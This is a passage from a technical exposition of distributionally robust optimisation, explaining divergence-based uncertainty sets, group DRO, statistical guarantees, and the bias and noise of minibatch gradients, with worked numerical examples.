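| 1 | 5.317 | 5.302 | 5.549 | 6 |

With any smooth divergence, a small amount of robustness also raises the average loss very little. The average loss is flat at its minimum, the ERM solution, so a small step away raises it only to second order, while the variance usually has a slope there and falls to first order. *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models* (2017) derives this for expected rewards on new data. If δ measures the amount of robustness, the variance changes in proportion to δ, while the bias lowers the expected reward in proportion to δ².

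### Why they differ at large radii

The chi-square and KL penalties differ when weights are far from equal. Deleting an example has a smaller penalty under chi-square, at 0.5 against 1, but increasing its weight has a smaller penalty under KL. Doubling the weight gives a penalty of 0.5 under chi-square and 0.386 under KL. The penalties are 40.5 and 14.0 for a tenfold weight, and about 4,900 and 362 for a hundredfold weight. The KL adversary can therefore concentrate much more weight on a few examples with very high loss. For the earlier model that fails on one percent of examples, the KL adversary with r = 0.1 gives each failure about 8.1 times its usual weight, against 5.4 times under chi-square.

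Duchi and Namkoong show how the cost of large weights determines the treatment of large losses. They use the Cressie-Read family, in which the cost grows like w to the power k. The chi-square divergence is the case k = 2, and KL is the limit as k falls to 1. For k above 1, the robust objective is the smallest value over η of

η + (1 + k(k − 1)r)^(1/k) × (average of max(z − η, 0)^p)^(1/p), with p = k/(k − 1)

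For chi-square (k = 2), p is 2, so the formula squares each loss's excess over the threshold. With k = 1.5, p is 3 and the formula cubes the excess. As k goes to infinity, p falls towards 1 and the formula approaches the one for CVaR. At the same radius, a smaller k gives a larger uncertainty set and puts more emphasis on the worst losses.

The tail of the loss distribution determines whether the population objective is finite. The chi-square version requires a finite average of loss², while the KL penalty requires a finite average of exp(t × loss), which is a much stronger condition. Suppose a regression model has normally distributed errors with variance 1 and uses the squared loss. The average of loss² is finite, but the tilted objective is infinite for every t of 0.5 or more. On a finite sample the objective is still finite, but the largest few losses determine most of its value, and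 it tends to keep growing as more data arrive. A large tilt is therefore risky with unbounded losses.

These choices matter less if the loss only records whether an answer is wrong. With losses of 0 and 1, the robust objective depends only on the error rate, and the worst case over reweightings of this kind never falls when the error rate rises. The classifier with the lowest error rate therefore also has the lowest robust objective. *The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie--Read Divergences* (2026), which studies how many examples such learning needs, cautions that the statistical problem still differs from the classical one. Small error rates show why, since with a chi-square radius of 0.1, an error rate of 0.01 percent already gives a robust objective of 0.46 percent. Training normally uses a loss with many possible values, such as cross-entropy, and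 the choice of divergence then affects which model has the lowest objective.

### Reweighting only labelled groups

A divergence limits how far the adversary may go, but any example with a high loss is a permissible target. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, object that this can produce overly pessimistic models, which prepare for implausible distributions. They use group DRO, in which someone labels the groups in advance and the adversary may change only the proportions in which they occur. Within a group every example keeps the same weight. The weighted loss is then an average of the group averages, and the adversary can do no better than put everything on the worst group:

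group DRO objective = largest average loss among the groups

The worst-group objective, which is the highest average loss of any group, depends on the group labels. Suppose the four losses are 0, 1, 1 and 6. If one group has losses 0 and 1 and the other has 1 and 6, the objective is 3.5. If one group has 0 and 6 and the other has 1 and 1, it is 3. CVaR at α = 0.5 averages the largest half of the losses, which gives 3.5, the highest worst-group average that any split into two equal groups could give.

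One of their data sets shows how group labels limit the adversary's choices. Its 4,795 photographs of birds are divided into four groups by whether the bird is a waterbird or a landbird and whether the background is water or land. The smallest group, waterbirds on land, has 56 photographs. A chi-square constraint would need a radius of about 42 to let the adversary put all its weight on those 56, and the adversary could then choose any other 56 instead, including blurred or mislabelled ones. Group DRO rules out those other choices. But it doesn't protect unlabelled subgroups, and a group's average can still hide high losses within the group.

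Li and colleagues combine the two ideas by tilting the average losses of the groups, weighted by group size. If one group has losses of 0 and 1 and the other has losses of 1 and 6, a tilt of 0.5 gives 2.517, which lies between the overall average of 2 and the group DRO value of 3.5. A second tilt can be applied to the examples within each group. If it is negative, training can discount apparent outliers within a badly served group while still emphasising the group as a whole.

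### Moving the data points

A Wasserstein uncertainty set lets the adversary change the examples themselves, whereas every adversary so far has worked with the losses of examples in the data. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one into the other. The adversary may brighten a photograph slightly or shift a measurement, as long as the average movement is at most r.

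The resulting penalty depends on how fast the loss changes with the input. If moving an input by a distance d never changes its loss by more than L × d, then an average movement of r raises the average loss by at most L × r:

Wasserstein robust objective ≤ mean + r × L

The smallest such L is the loss's Lipschitz constant. Kuhn and colleagues show that the bound is exact when the loss is convex in the input and the inputs can be any vectors. If the limit is on the root-mean-square movement instead, the penalty for smooth losses and small r is approximately r times the root-mean-square size of the loss's gradient with respect to the input. This term also comes from the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, applied here to gradients and movements instead of losses and weights.

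The Wasserstein objective therefore can't be computed from the losses 0, 1, 1 and 6 alone. Its penalty depends on how sharply the losses change when the inputs change slightly, so it can be large for a model with four equal losses and small for one with very uneven losses. If we fit a single guess θ to the numbers −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, with loss |θ − X|, the Lipschitz constant is 1 for every θ. The Wasserstein objective is then the average loss plus the radius r, so it has the same minimiser as ERM for every r. A Wasserstein set can protect against perturbed inputs, but it does not necessarily reduce the loss on rare examples that the model already gets wrong.

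## What the robustness guarantees promise

Theorems about the robust objective give two different guarantees, depending on the radius r. If r shrinks as ρ/n, the guarantee concerns sampling error, meaning how well the model will do on new data from the training distribution. If r stays fixed as the data grow, the guarantee concerns other distributions, including those that consist entirely of a subgroup nobody has labelled. Duchi and Namkoong draw this distinction in their later paper, on uniform performance, as do Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*

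A radius of ρ/n and a fixed radius have very different effects when there is a lot of data. The standard error of the average loss is the standard deviation of the losses divided by √n. By the variance identity, a radius of ρ/n adds √(2ρ) standard errors to the average, so ρ = 3 adds 2.45. With a million examples, this radius is 0.000003, which is just large enough to allow six examples to be deleted. At that sample size, a fixed radius of 0.1 would add about 447 standard errors, far more than is needed to allow for an unlucky sample.

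### Sampling error on the same distribution

For models whose losses lie in an interval of length M, Duchi and Namkoong prove a bound that they call a certificate. With high probability,

population risk ≤ robust objective + C × ρ/n

where C is a constant that depends on the loss and the family of models. Everything on the right comes from the training data or from known constants, so a user can compute the limit after training. The average loss can miss the population risk by an amount of order 1/√n. The robust objective already includes an allowance of that order, which leaves a remainder of only order 1/n.

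Their Theorem 3 gives the details. The number t sets the confidence, and ρ must be at least 9t. N is the number of models needed so that every model in the family has losses within ε of one of theirs on any 2n examples. If t is at least ln 12 and n is at least 8M²/t, then with probability at least 1 − 2(3N + 1)e^(−t), every θ satisfies

R(θ) ≤ robust objective + 11Mρ/(3n) + (2 + 4√(2t/n)) × ε

and the θ that minimises the robust objective also satisfies

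R(θ) ≤ smallest value of [risk + 2√(2ρ × loss variance / n)] + 19Mρ/(3n) + (2 + 4√(2t/n)) × ε

The first inequality holds for every model in the family, so it still applies if training stops before reaching the minimum. The second compares the chosen model with the best available compromise between risk and variance. The excess risk of the robust solution is of order ρ/n if some model has the lowest risk and almost no variance, but the theorem guarantees only the usual 1/√n rate if the best model has high variance.

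The constants in the bound are large. For a single model fixed in advance, with losses between 0 and 1 and a variance of 0.01, 95 percent confidence requires a ρ of about 46. This adds 9.6 standard errors, and the bound is tighter than Hoeffding's only above about 390,000 examples. For a linear model with d parameters, ρ must grow in proportion to d × ln n. If we measure complexity by the number of parameters, the bound is useless for a network with more parameters than examples. Duchi and Namkoong also prove a version with a finer measure of complexity, which covers some families with infinitely many parameters. Both versions are more informative about how the error shrinks with n than about its size for a particular data set.

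### A case where ERM learns more slowly

A tighter upper bound does not prove that a method is better, since the other method's bound may be loose. Duchi and Namkoong therefore construct a problem in which ERM provably does worse. The data take the values −1, 0 and 1. The value 0 has probability δ, and the other two values are equally likely. The model is a single guess θ between −1 and 1, with loss |θ − X| − |X|. Subtracting |X| does not affect ERM, because |X| does not depend on θ. The expected loss is δ|θ|, so the best guess is 0, and a guess of 1 or −1 has an excess risk of δ.

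ERM picks the sample median, which is 1 if more than half the sample are 1s. Let δ = 1/√n. The sample then contains about √n zeros, but the difference between the number of 1s and the number of −1s has a standard deviation of almost √n. The size of this difference is often larger than the number of zeros, and the median is then 1 or −1. For n of at least 20, ERM has an excess risk of at least 1/√n with probability at least 0.088. The probability approaches 0.32 as n grows.

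The robust solution benefits because the loss at θ = 0 is zero on every example, so reweighting cannot raise it. Every other value of θ is penalised in proportion to |θ|. With ρ = 3 ln n, Duchi and Namkoong obtain an excess risk of at most 45 ln n / n, with probability at least 1 − 4/n.

That bound is below 1/√n only when n exceeds about 330,000. Even that threshold seems too low, because the stated probability relies on a factor of e^(−ρ), whereas Theorem 3 as printed gives only e^(−ρ/9). Making ρ nine times larger restores the stated probability but raises the constant from 45 to 405, which raises the threshold to about 50 million examples.

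The method performs much better than its bound guarantees. For n = 100 and ρ = 3 ln n, direct calculation shows that the robust guess is exactly 0 unless 1s or −1s make up more than 73 percent of the sample, which happens in fewer than one sample in a million. ERM returns 1 or −1 in about 27 percent of samples of that size.

Duchi and Namkoong acknowledge that they constructed this example specially, and another of their examples is less favourable to the robust method. Let X be 1 with probability (1 + δ)/2 and −1 otherwise, with loss |θ − X|. The best θ is 1. Setting θ to 0 gives a loss of 1 whatever X is, so the loss has no variance, but the excess risk is δ. ERM returns 1 or −1, with an excess risk of 0 or 2δ. If δ = 1/√n and n is large, ERM returns −1 in about 16 percent of samples, so its excess risk averages 0.32δ. If ρ is large enough to keep the robust solution at 0, it avoids the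 worst outcome, but its excess risk is always δ, about three times ERM's average.

### The cost when ERM already works well

In many standard problems ERM is close to the best possible method, and the penalty can only pull the estimate away from the right answer. Suppose there is one parameter and the population risk has its minimum at θ*, where its curvature is h. Let s′ be the slope of the standard deviation of the loss at θ*. The penalty adds a slope of √(2ρ/n) × s′ to the objective, which moves the minimum by approximately

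−√(2ρ/n) × s′ / h

Theorem 6 of Duchi and Namkoong establishes a shift of this kind for smooth losses with any number of parameters. For large n, the robust estimate has the same random scatter as the ERM estimate, but around a shifted centre. (The printed theorem omits the division by the curvature, which is needed because doubling every loss doubles s′ but cannot move the minimum.) The shift raises the risk by about ρ × s′²/(hn). The excess risk of ERM is also of order 1/n in these problems, so for a fixed ρ the penalty does not slow the rate of learning.

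The shift disappears in linear regression when the model is correct and the noise is normal, which Duchi and Namkoong found somewhat surprising. With half the squared error as the loss, an example with inputs x and noise e has loss e²/2 at the true parameters, and its gradient is −e × x. The gradient of the loss's standard deviation is proportional to the covariance between the loss and its gradient. That covariance involves the average of e³, which is zero because the noise is symmetric and positive and negative errors cancel. With skewed noise, the robust estimate of the intercept would generally shift.

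### Shifted data and hidden subgroups

For a fixed radius, the expected loss on new data is by definition at most the robust objective, provided the data come from a distribution in the uncertainty set. The scope of this guarantee depends on which distributions the radius includes.

Consider a subgroup that makes up a share p of the population, and suppose that all new data come from it. Each member then has a relative weight of 1/p and everyone else has a weight of 0. The chi-square divergence is

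½ × [p × (1/p − 1)² + (1 − p)] = ½ × (1/p − 1)

A chi-square set of radius r includes the distribution of every subgroup whose share p of the population is at least 1/(1 + 2r), whether or not anyone has identified that subgroup.

| Smallest subgroup in the set | Radius r | Standard deviations added, √(2r) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 1 |
| 33.3% | 1 | 1.41 |
| 10% | 4.5 | 3 |
| 5% | 9.5 | 4.36 |
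| 1% | 49.5 | 9.95 |

If a subgroup's share rises from p to q and nothing else changes, the divergence is (q − p)²/(2p(1 − p)). A radius of 0.1 therefore lets a 5 percent subgroup grow to about 15 percent, and a radius of 2.13 lets it reach half.

The bound on a subgroup's loss is often loose, because the set also contains many distributions that are not subgroups. For the losses 0, 1, 1 and 6, the robust objective at r = 1 is 5.302, but the average loss over the worst third of the data, which is CVaR at level 1/3, is only 4.75. CVaR at this level gives no example more than three times its usual weight, while the chi-square adversary gives the loss of 6 3.442 times its usual weight. CVaR is therefore a closer fit if the only aim is to protect subgroups above a certain size.

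Duchi and Namkoong show how this protection works when the data come from a mixture of populations with different means. Suppose 90 percent of the data have mean 0 and 10 percent have mean 10, with normal noise of variance 1 in both groups. The model is a single number, and the loss is half the squared error. The ERM solution is 1. As the CVaR level falls towards zero, the robust solution moves to 5, halfway between the groups, although the method uses no group labels. The minority's expected loss falls from 41 to 13, but the majority's rises from 1 to 13, so the expected loss over the whole population rises from 5 to 13. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much the minority's losses matter.

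### How much more data a fixed radius needs

The training data give only an estimate of the worst case over the population, and rare events make it hard to estimate. Suppose a model has a loss of 1 on one example in 10,000 and 0 on the rest. Its average loss is 0.0001, but with r = 1 its robust objective on the population is 0.0142. A sample of 5,000 examples has about a 61 percent chance of containing no failures, in which case the average loss and the robust objective are both zero on the sample. The error in the robust objective is then 142 times the error in the average.

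How serious this is depends on the shape of the divergence. Duchi and Namkoong studied bounded losses with the Cressie-Read family of divergences, indexed by the power k. For k of 2 or more, which includes chi-square, the excess robust risk shrinks as 1/√n, up to a logarithmic factor. For k between 1 and 2, it shrinks more slowly, as n^(−(k−1)/k). With k = 1.5 this is n^(−1/3), so halving the error takes eight times as much data, compared with four times at the 1/√n rate. They also prove lower bounds that match these rates in n up to logarithmic factors, so no other method can do substantially better in the worst case.

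*The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie--Read Divergences* gives more exact results for classifiers, where the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. With a chi-square radius of r, coming within ε of the lowest possible robust error rate takes about (1 + r)/ε² examples, up to constants and logarithmic factors. Without the robustness requirement, the number is proportional to 1/ε². Earlier work by Zhou and Liu had only shown that the robust number was between 1/ε² and 1/ε⁴, which differ by a factor of 10,000 when ε is 0.01. If p is the smallest protected share, the factor 1 + r equals (1 + 1/p)/2, which is 2 for subgroups of a third and 10.5 for subgroups of 5 percent. The number of examples needed therefore grows roughly in proportion to 1/p, as does the number someone would have to collect to get a given number from the subgroup.

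Robustness increases the number of examples needed more sharply if some classifier in the family makes no errors. Ordinary learning then needs about 1/ε examples, but robust learning needs about 1/ε + r/ε². A small error rate p becomes roughly √(2rp) in the worst case, so a robust error rate of 1 percent at r = 1 requires an ordinary error rate of about 0.005 percent.

KL divergence is much harder to work with. Li (2026), in *Sample Average Approximation for Distributionally Robust Optimization with φ-divergences*, studied the simpler task of estimating the worst-case expectation of a single bounded quantity. For KL, his lower bound on the number of examples grows exponentially in r/ε, the ratio of the radius to the error. If losses lie between 0 and 1 and r = 0.1, any method that uses 20,000 examples will, on some distribution, err by at least 0.005 with probability at least 1/4. Halving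 the error to 0.0025 raises the number of examples in this bound from 20,000 to about 6 million. For chi-square, halving the error roughly quadruples the bound.

Li shows that, with total variation, no sample size is enough to estimate the worst case for every distribution. At r = 0.1, the adversary can move a tenth of the weight onto a failure that happens once in a billion cases. The true worst-case error rate is then just over 10 percent, but a sample of ordinary size will probably contain no such failure, so the estimate from it will be zero.

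### What the uncertainty set leaves out

Reweighting cannot produce an input that the data do not contain, because any multiple of zero is zero. If 0.1% of the photographs in a population show night scenes, a radius of 499.5 includes a shift to night scenes alone, but no radius is large enough if none of them do. Birrell and Shen (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences*, point out that this rules out pure reweighting as a defence against deliberately altered inputs. They use both optimal-transport sets, which include the Wasserstein sets of the previous section, and sets that let the adversary alter examples as well as reweight them.

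For optimal-transport sets, the best robust value on the sample is provably close to the best robust value on the population. If the losses lie between 0 and 1, the chance that one exceeds the other by 2D + ε is at most exp(−2ε²n), which is about 0.0003 for n = 10,000 examples and ε = 0.02. D depends on the complexity of the family and, under suitable conditions, falls towards zero as n grows. The proof also requires that the loss does not change too quickly with the input. These sets still cover only inputs close to those in the data, so they would not help much with night scenes either.

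Users also have to choose the radius ρ, but they cannot measure the right value. For sampling error, the theory links ρ to the desired confidence and the complexity of the model. But users cannot tell from the training data how future data will differ. Duchi and Namkoong call the right choice of radius and divergence an important open question, and offer two heuristics. The first sorts the training data by the value to be predicted, splits them into five equal groups and holds out a fifth of each. It then selects the settings with the lowest loss on the worst held-out group. The second uses a small extra data set from a population on which the model is likely to do badly. In one simulation, they used 100 such observations to choose the settings and 1,000 examples for training. Both heuristics are reasonable, but neither guarantees anything about a shift outside the chosen set.

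A large radius includes more shifts, but many of them are implausible. A radius of 9.5 protects every 5 percent subgroup, including the 5 percent of examples with the worst labelling errors. The adversary can also change the relation between inputs and labels, whereas most methods for adapting a model to new data assume that only the mix of inputs changes. Duchi and Namkoong acknowledge that their approach is more conservative for this reason. The robust model is not guaranteed to do better than ERM on a shift that is not the worst case.

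### When the loss only counts errors

Hu and colleagues found that this freedom can defeat the purpose of the method in classification. For the 0-1 loss, which only counts errors, they proved the result in the previous section: the classifier with the lowest error rate also has the lowest robust objective. The adversary gains nothing by treating one error differently from another, so it only has to decide how much weight errors get in total. Under a chi-square constraint, an error rate of p becomes

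p + √(2r × p × (1 − p))

until this reaches 1, at p = 1/(1 + 2r). That is also the subgroup threshold, because from there on the errors themselves form a subgroup large enough to be in the set. With r = 1, error rates of 1, 5 and 20 percent become 15.1, 35.8 and 76.6 percent, and anything from a third upwards becomes 100 percent. Less accurate classifiers can share the lowest robust objective only when even the best one has a worst-case error rate of 100 percent.

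Suppose one classifier misclassifies everyone in a 5 percent subgroup and no one else, while a second misclassifies 6 percent of every subgroup. Most people who want robustness would choose the second. But at r = 1 the robust objective is 35.8 percent for the first and 39.6 percent for the second, so minimising it favours the first. The adversary can put extra weight on the second classifier's errors even if they have nothing in common.

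Hu and colleagues propose adding structure to the uncertainty set. The user divides the data into groups, for example by class or by where and when someone collected them. As in group DRO, the adversary may change only the proportions of the groups, but here a divergence limit applies. If no group's weight reaches zero, the chi-square version gives

average error rate + √(2r × variance of the error rate between groups)

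The first classifier still scores 35.8 percent if the 5 percent subgroup is one of the groups. The second has the same error rate in every group, so it scores 6 percent and now ranks first. Group DRO would rank them the same way. On a letter-recognition data set, Hu and colleagues' structured training reduced the worst-case error under changes in class proportions from 36.6 to 22.5 percent, but it raised the ordinary error from 14.3 to 19.3 percent. It also requires someone to specify the groups, and not having to do so was one of the main attractions of the original method.

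One reply to Hu and colleagues is that training normally uses a surrogate such as cross-entropy instead of the 0-1 loss. Two classifiers with the same error rate can then have different values of the robust objective, so the argument above fails.

Hu and colleagues anticipated this reply and extended their result to common surrogate losses, under the stronger assumptions that the model can represent any function and the true distribution is known. If the model predicted the less common label for some input, the more common label would have the higher loss there. The adversary would then give the more common label even more weight, so the model would do better to predict that label instead. The robust solution therefore makes the same predictions as the classifier with the lowest error rate on the training distribution.

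For real models, which are limited and learn from finite data, Hu and colleagues prove only that a solution of the robust problem also solves ERM with a steeper loss, whose slope is the original slope multiplied by a weight that never falls as the loss rises. They conclude that robust training mainly makes a classifier more sensitive to outliers. But their proof does not show that the classifier's predictions match those of ordinary training, because a limited model cannot fit every example and a steeper loss can change which ones it gets wrong.

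A robust surrogate loss limits the error rate in every subgroup that the uncertainty set includes. When a model misclassifies an example, it gives the correct label a probability of at most one half, so the cross-entropy loss on that example is at least 0.693. If the robust cross-entropy on the population is 0.2, no such subgroup can have an error rate above 0.2/0.693, or about 29 percent. Minimising the robust cross-entropy lowers this limit, but a subgroup's actual error rate may not fall.

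## Why small batches give biased and noisy gradients

Training on small random batches works for ERM because every example has the same weight, whichever batch it is in. In the robust objective, an example's weight depends on how its loss compares with all the others, and a minibatch contains only a few of those. If the adversary reweights only the examples inside the batch, the average of the resulting gradients differs from the gradient of the robust objective, and this difference is the gradient bias. The batch gradients also vary around their average, which is gradient noise. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Bias and Variance Reduction* (2023) splits the mean squared error of a gradient estimate into the squared bias plus the variance. Shrinking the step size reduces the effect of the noise but does not remove the bias.

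### The four losses in small batches

With r = 0.1, the robust objective for the losses 0, 1, 1 and 6 is 3.049, which is a mean of 2 plus a penalty of 1.049. Suppose each training step draws two of the four examples at random, with replacement. (Pairs from a large data set with these losses in the same proportions would behave the same way.) If the two losses differ, the adversary gives the larger one a relative weight of 1.447 and the smaller one 0.553. The penalty on the pair is then 0.447 times half the difference between the losses. Half the difference averages 1.125 over the 16 ordered pairs, so the penalty averages 0.503, less than half the penalty on all four examples. In a batch of one, there is nothing to reweight, so the penalty is zero and the method reduces to ERM.

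The table shows the average penalty and the average weight that each example receives, with equal weights for tied losses.

| Batch | Weight on 0 | Weight on each 1 | Weight on 6 | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One example | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Two, with replacement | 0.665 | 1 | 1.335 | 0.503 |
| Four, with replacement | 0.570 | 0.941 | 1.548 | 0.792 |
| All four examples | 0.619 | 0.809 | 1.763 | 1.049 |

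In a batch of two, a loss of 1 gets a weight of 1.447 when paired with a 0 and 0.553 when paired with a 6. Its average weight over all possible partners is 1, but its correct weight is 0.809. The weights in a pair also don't reflect how large the worst loss is, because a 6 paired with a 0 gets the same weight as a 1 paired with a 0. Batches of four still understate the penalty, even though they are as large as the data set, because most of them repeat some examples and omit others.

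This bias can change which model training selects. A model with a loss of 2.7 on every example has a robust objective of 2.7, which is better than the uneven model's 3.049. With batches of two, however, the uneven model scores 2.503 and looks better. With batches of four, it scores 2.792, and the order is correct again.

### Why batches err on the low side

The dual form of CVaR shows where the error comes from. At α = 0.5, CVaR is the minimum over η of η + 2 × the average of max(z − η, 0). For the four losses, this minimum is 3.5, at η = 1. If every pair used η = 1, the expression would also average 3.5 over the 16 pairs, because for a fixed η it is an ordinary average. But each pair has its own minimising η. For a pair of two 0s, moving η from 1 to 0 lowers the value from 1 to 0, and for a pair of two 6s, moving η from 1 to 6 lowers it from 11 to 6. None of the other 14 pairs can improve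 on η = 1. The average therefore falls by (1 + 5)/16 = 0.375, to 3.125.

The average of several functions' minimums is at most the minimum of their average. Levy, Carmon and colleagues use this fact in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* to show that the minibatch objective, which is the robust objective on a random batch averaged over all batches, never exceeds the true one. This bound holds for CVaR and for both the chi-square constraint and the chi-square penalty. For the constraint, the minimisation fits two numbers separately to each batch, a threshold and a multiplier on the divergence.

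The average batch gradient is the gradient of the minibatch objective, so with a convex loss and suitable step sizes, training converges to the minimum of that objective. The amount by which the true robust objective then exceeds its own minimum is called the bias floor, and more steps cannot remove it.

### What two examples can estimate

The plain variance doesn't have this problem. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Measures of Variability for Risk-averse Policy Gradient*, recall an identity due to the statistician Corrado Gini, that the variance is half the expected squared difference between two independent draws. For the four losses, the squared difference averages 11 over the 16 pairs, and half of that is 5.5, the correct variance. Differentiating the identity gives an estimate of the variance's gradient from two examples:

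(loss 1 − loss 2) × (gradient 1 − gradient 2)

The gradient of the variance contains the average loss multiplied by the average gradient. Multiplying a single example's loss by its own gradient gives a biased estimate of that product, because the two are generally correlated. Taking the loss from one example and the gradient from a second, independent example gives an unbiased estimate.

A small batch of b examples gives an unbiased estimate of the mean plus a multiple of the variance if the sample variance has b − 1 in the denominator. Levy and colleagues point out that this correction also works for the chi-square penalty when λ is at least as large as the range of the losses, because no weight is then clipped. Without the correction, the average penalty is (b − 1)/b times the true one. At λ = 5, the true penalty on the four losses is 0.55, and uncorrected pairs give an average of 0.275.

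The correction fails for the standard deviation, whose gradient is the gradient of the variance divided by twice the standard deviation of the whole data set. A batch can only estimate this divisor, and dividing by an estimate reintroduces bias. No formula for a batch of fixed size can avoid this bias in general. Suppose the loss is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The expected value of any formula applied to b independent examples is then a polynomial in p. The standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), which is not a polynomial, so no such formula is unbiased for every p. The same argument rules out an unbiased formula for the chi-square-constrained objective, for CVaR below level 1, and for the chi-square penalty once clipping can occur.

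We can say precisely what training on pairs minimises instead. For r up to 0.5 it is

mean + √(2r) × half the average absolute difference between two losses

Luo and colleagues recommend half the average absolute difference, called the Gini deviation, as a measure of spread in its own right. In their reinforcement-learning experiments, penalties based on variance made training unstable, while the Gini deviation performed consistently. But it is a poor substitute for the standard deviation when failures are rare. For the earlier model that fails on one percent of examples, the standard deviation is 0.0995 and the Gini deviation is 0.0099, so training on pairs would apply about a tenth of the intended penalty.

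### How fast the bias shrinks

Levy and colleagues bound the gap between the true objective and the minibatch objective for a batch of b independent examples whose losses lie in an interval of length M. The bounds below leave out constant factors.

| Objective | Largest gap | Increase in b that halves the bound |
|---|---|---|
| CVaR at level α | M / √(αb) | 4 times |
| Chi-square constraint of radius r | M × √((1 + r) × ln b / b) | slightly more than 4 times |
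| Chi-square penalty with price λ | M² / (λb) | 2 times |

These bounds hold for every model at once, so they also limit the bias floor. If the gap between the true and minibatch objectives is never more than δ, the model with the lowest minibatch objective (A) has a true objective within δ of that of the truly best model (B). This is because A's true objective is at most δ above its minibatch objective, which is no higher than B's minibatch objective. B's minibatch objective is in turn no higher than B's true objective.

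The constants make the CVaR bound uninformative for small batches. The proof gives a bound of 3M/√(αb), which is below the trivial bound of M only if αb exceeds 9. At α = 0.01, the batch size must therefore exceed 900.

For some data, the slow rates are still unavoidable, apart from constants and a logarithm. For CVaR, this happens when a model has a loss of 1 on exactly a fraction α of examples and 0 on the rest. Its CVaR is 1, the highest possible. A batch with too few of the high-loss examples gives an estimate below 1, but a batch with too many still gives 1, so the estimate is too low on average.

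The bias shrinks faster with batch size when the losses are spread out more smoothly. Suppose the examples are sorted by loss, and moving up the ranking by a fraction u of the data never raises the loss by more than K × u. Levy and colleagues prove that the bias is then at most K/(b + 1) for all three objectives, however large the uncertainty set. For losses spread evenly between 0 and 1, K is 1, so the bias for a batch of 64 is at most about 0.015. For CVaR, the losses only need to be smooth near the cutoff between the worst fraction α and the rest. The condition fails when the losses form two separate clusters, as they do if a model is good on nearly everything and very bad on a few cases.

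A bound on the objective does not directly bound the error in its gradient. *Contextual Distributionally Robust Optimization with Causal and Continuous Structure* (2026) bounds the gradient bias of a different robust objective, which uses a smooth exponential weighting, and finds that this bias also shrinks at least as fast as 1/b.

### Gradient noise

Let G be the size of the largest gradient on any single example. Under ERM, the variance of a batch gradient is at most G²/b. Levy and colleagues prove bounds of order G²/(αb) for CVaR and (1 + M/λ) × G²/b for the chi-square penalty. All three bounds shrink in proportion to 1/b, but the CVaR bound is about 1/α times as large as ERM's. Only about αb of the examples in a batch contribute to a CVaR gradient, so at α = 0.01 a batch of 6,400 averages about as many gradients as an ERM batch of 64. *An adaptive importance sampling algorithm for risk-averse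 optimization* (2025) concludes that methods which enlarge their samples to control the noise have to enlarge them faster as the tail gets rarer.

The chi-square constraint has no such general guarantee. As with the losses of 2, 2, 2 and 2.001, the adversary uses its whole radius even if the losses barely differ. Levy and colleagues turn this into a counterexample with three kinds of example. With r = 1 and batches of 100, it looks like this:

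| Loss | Share of the data | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.0% | −G |
| 1/3000 | 33.3% | +G |
| 1 | 0.7% | −G |

Half of all batches contain no loss of 1. In these batches the adversary puts almost all the weight on the losses of 1/3000, because they are the largest present, and the gradient is close to +G. If a batch contains one loss of 1, that example takes about 15 percent of the weight. The other examples share the rest almost equally, because the difference between 0 and 1/3000 no longer matters, and the gradient is about −0.43G. The true gradient is about −0.41G, so roughly half the steps move the model in the wrong direction, with a gradient more than twice the correct size.

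Larger batches would help on this data set, since only about one in a thousand batches of size 1,000 would miss the loss of 1. But for every batch size b above 4, some data set causes the same trouble, so no bound that covers all data sets can shrink as b grows. The main text of the paper gives the remaining variance as order r × G². That cannot be right for large r, since no batch gradient is larger than G. The proof in the appendix gives r²/(1 + r)² × G². The chi-square penalty avoids the problem because tiny differences between losses lead to tiny differences between weights.

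### Batches without a rare example

Suppose the aim is to minimise CVaR at α = 0.01. A random batch of 64 has about a 53 percent chance (0.99⁶⁴) of containing none of the worst one percent of examples, about a 34 percent chance of containing exactly one, and about a 13 percent chance of containing two or more.

With 64 examples, one percent of the batch is less than one example, so the adversary puts all the weight on the single largest loss. In 53 percent of steps, the batch contains no example from the worst one percent of the data, and the whole gradient comes from an example whose correct weight is zero. Changing α from 0.01 to 0.001 also has no effect at this batch size, since both reduce to the largest loss in the batch.

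Training then minimises the average of the largest of 64 losses. *Stochastic Optimization for Spectral Risk Measures* (Mehta, Roulet and colleagues, 2022) lists this kind of average as a risk measure of its own, the extremile. It is still a robust objective, with 96 percent of its weight on the worst five percent of examples, but only 47 percent is on the worst one percent. That may be acceptable to someone who mainly cares about the worst five percent, but someone who chose α = 0.01 because of a specific rare failure gets less than half the intended emphasis.

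A batch needs 299 examples to have a 95 percent chance of including at least one from the worst one percent. If a failure occurs once in 10,000 examples, a batch of 64 misses it 99.4 percent of the time.

Training the dual's η alongside θ removes the bias from CVaR's gradient estimates, but they are still noisy because few examples contribute to them. If CVaR averages the worst 1 percent of losses, then once η is at the right threshold, 99 percent of examples contribute nothing to the gradient on θ and the other 1 percent have their gradients multiplied by 100. *Adaptive Sampling for Stochastic Risk-Averse Learning* (2019) gives high gradient variance as a likely reason why this approach fails in stochastic training.

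### When the bias does little harm

In practice the bias is often much less damaging than the bounds allow. Levy and colleagues trained linear classifiers on image features from an existing neural network. One data set combined 60,000 handwritten digits with 600 typed ones, and the other was ImageNet, with 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. They tried CVaR, the chi-square constraint and the chi-square penalty, with batches of 10 or more. On ImageNet, even batches of 10 brought all three objectives within 2 percent of the lowest value reached in any run.

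Batches larger than 10 generally had a small bias floor on the digits too. The exception was the chi-square constraint with r = 1, which never came within 2 percent of the best value with batches of 50 but did with batches of 500. The chi-square penalty also failed to get that close with batches of 10, and the resulting classifiers performed more like ERM ones on new data. One would expect this from the four losses, since shrinking the batch moves the objective towards the plain average.

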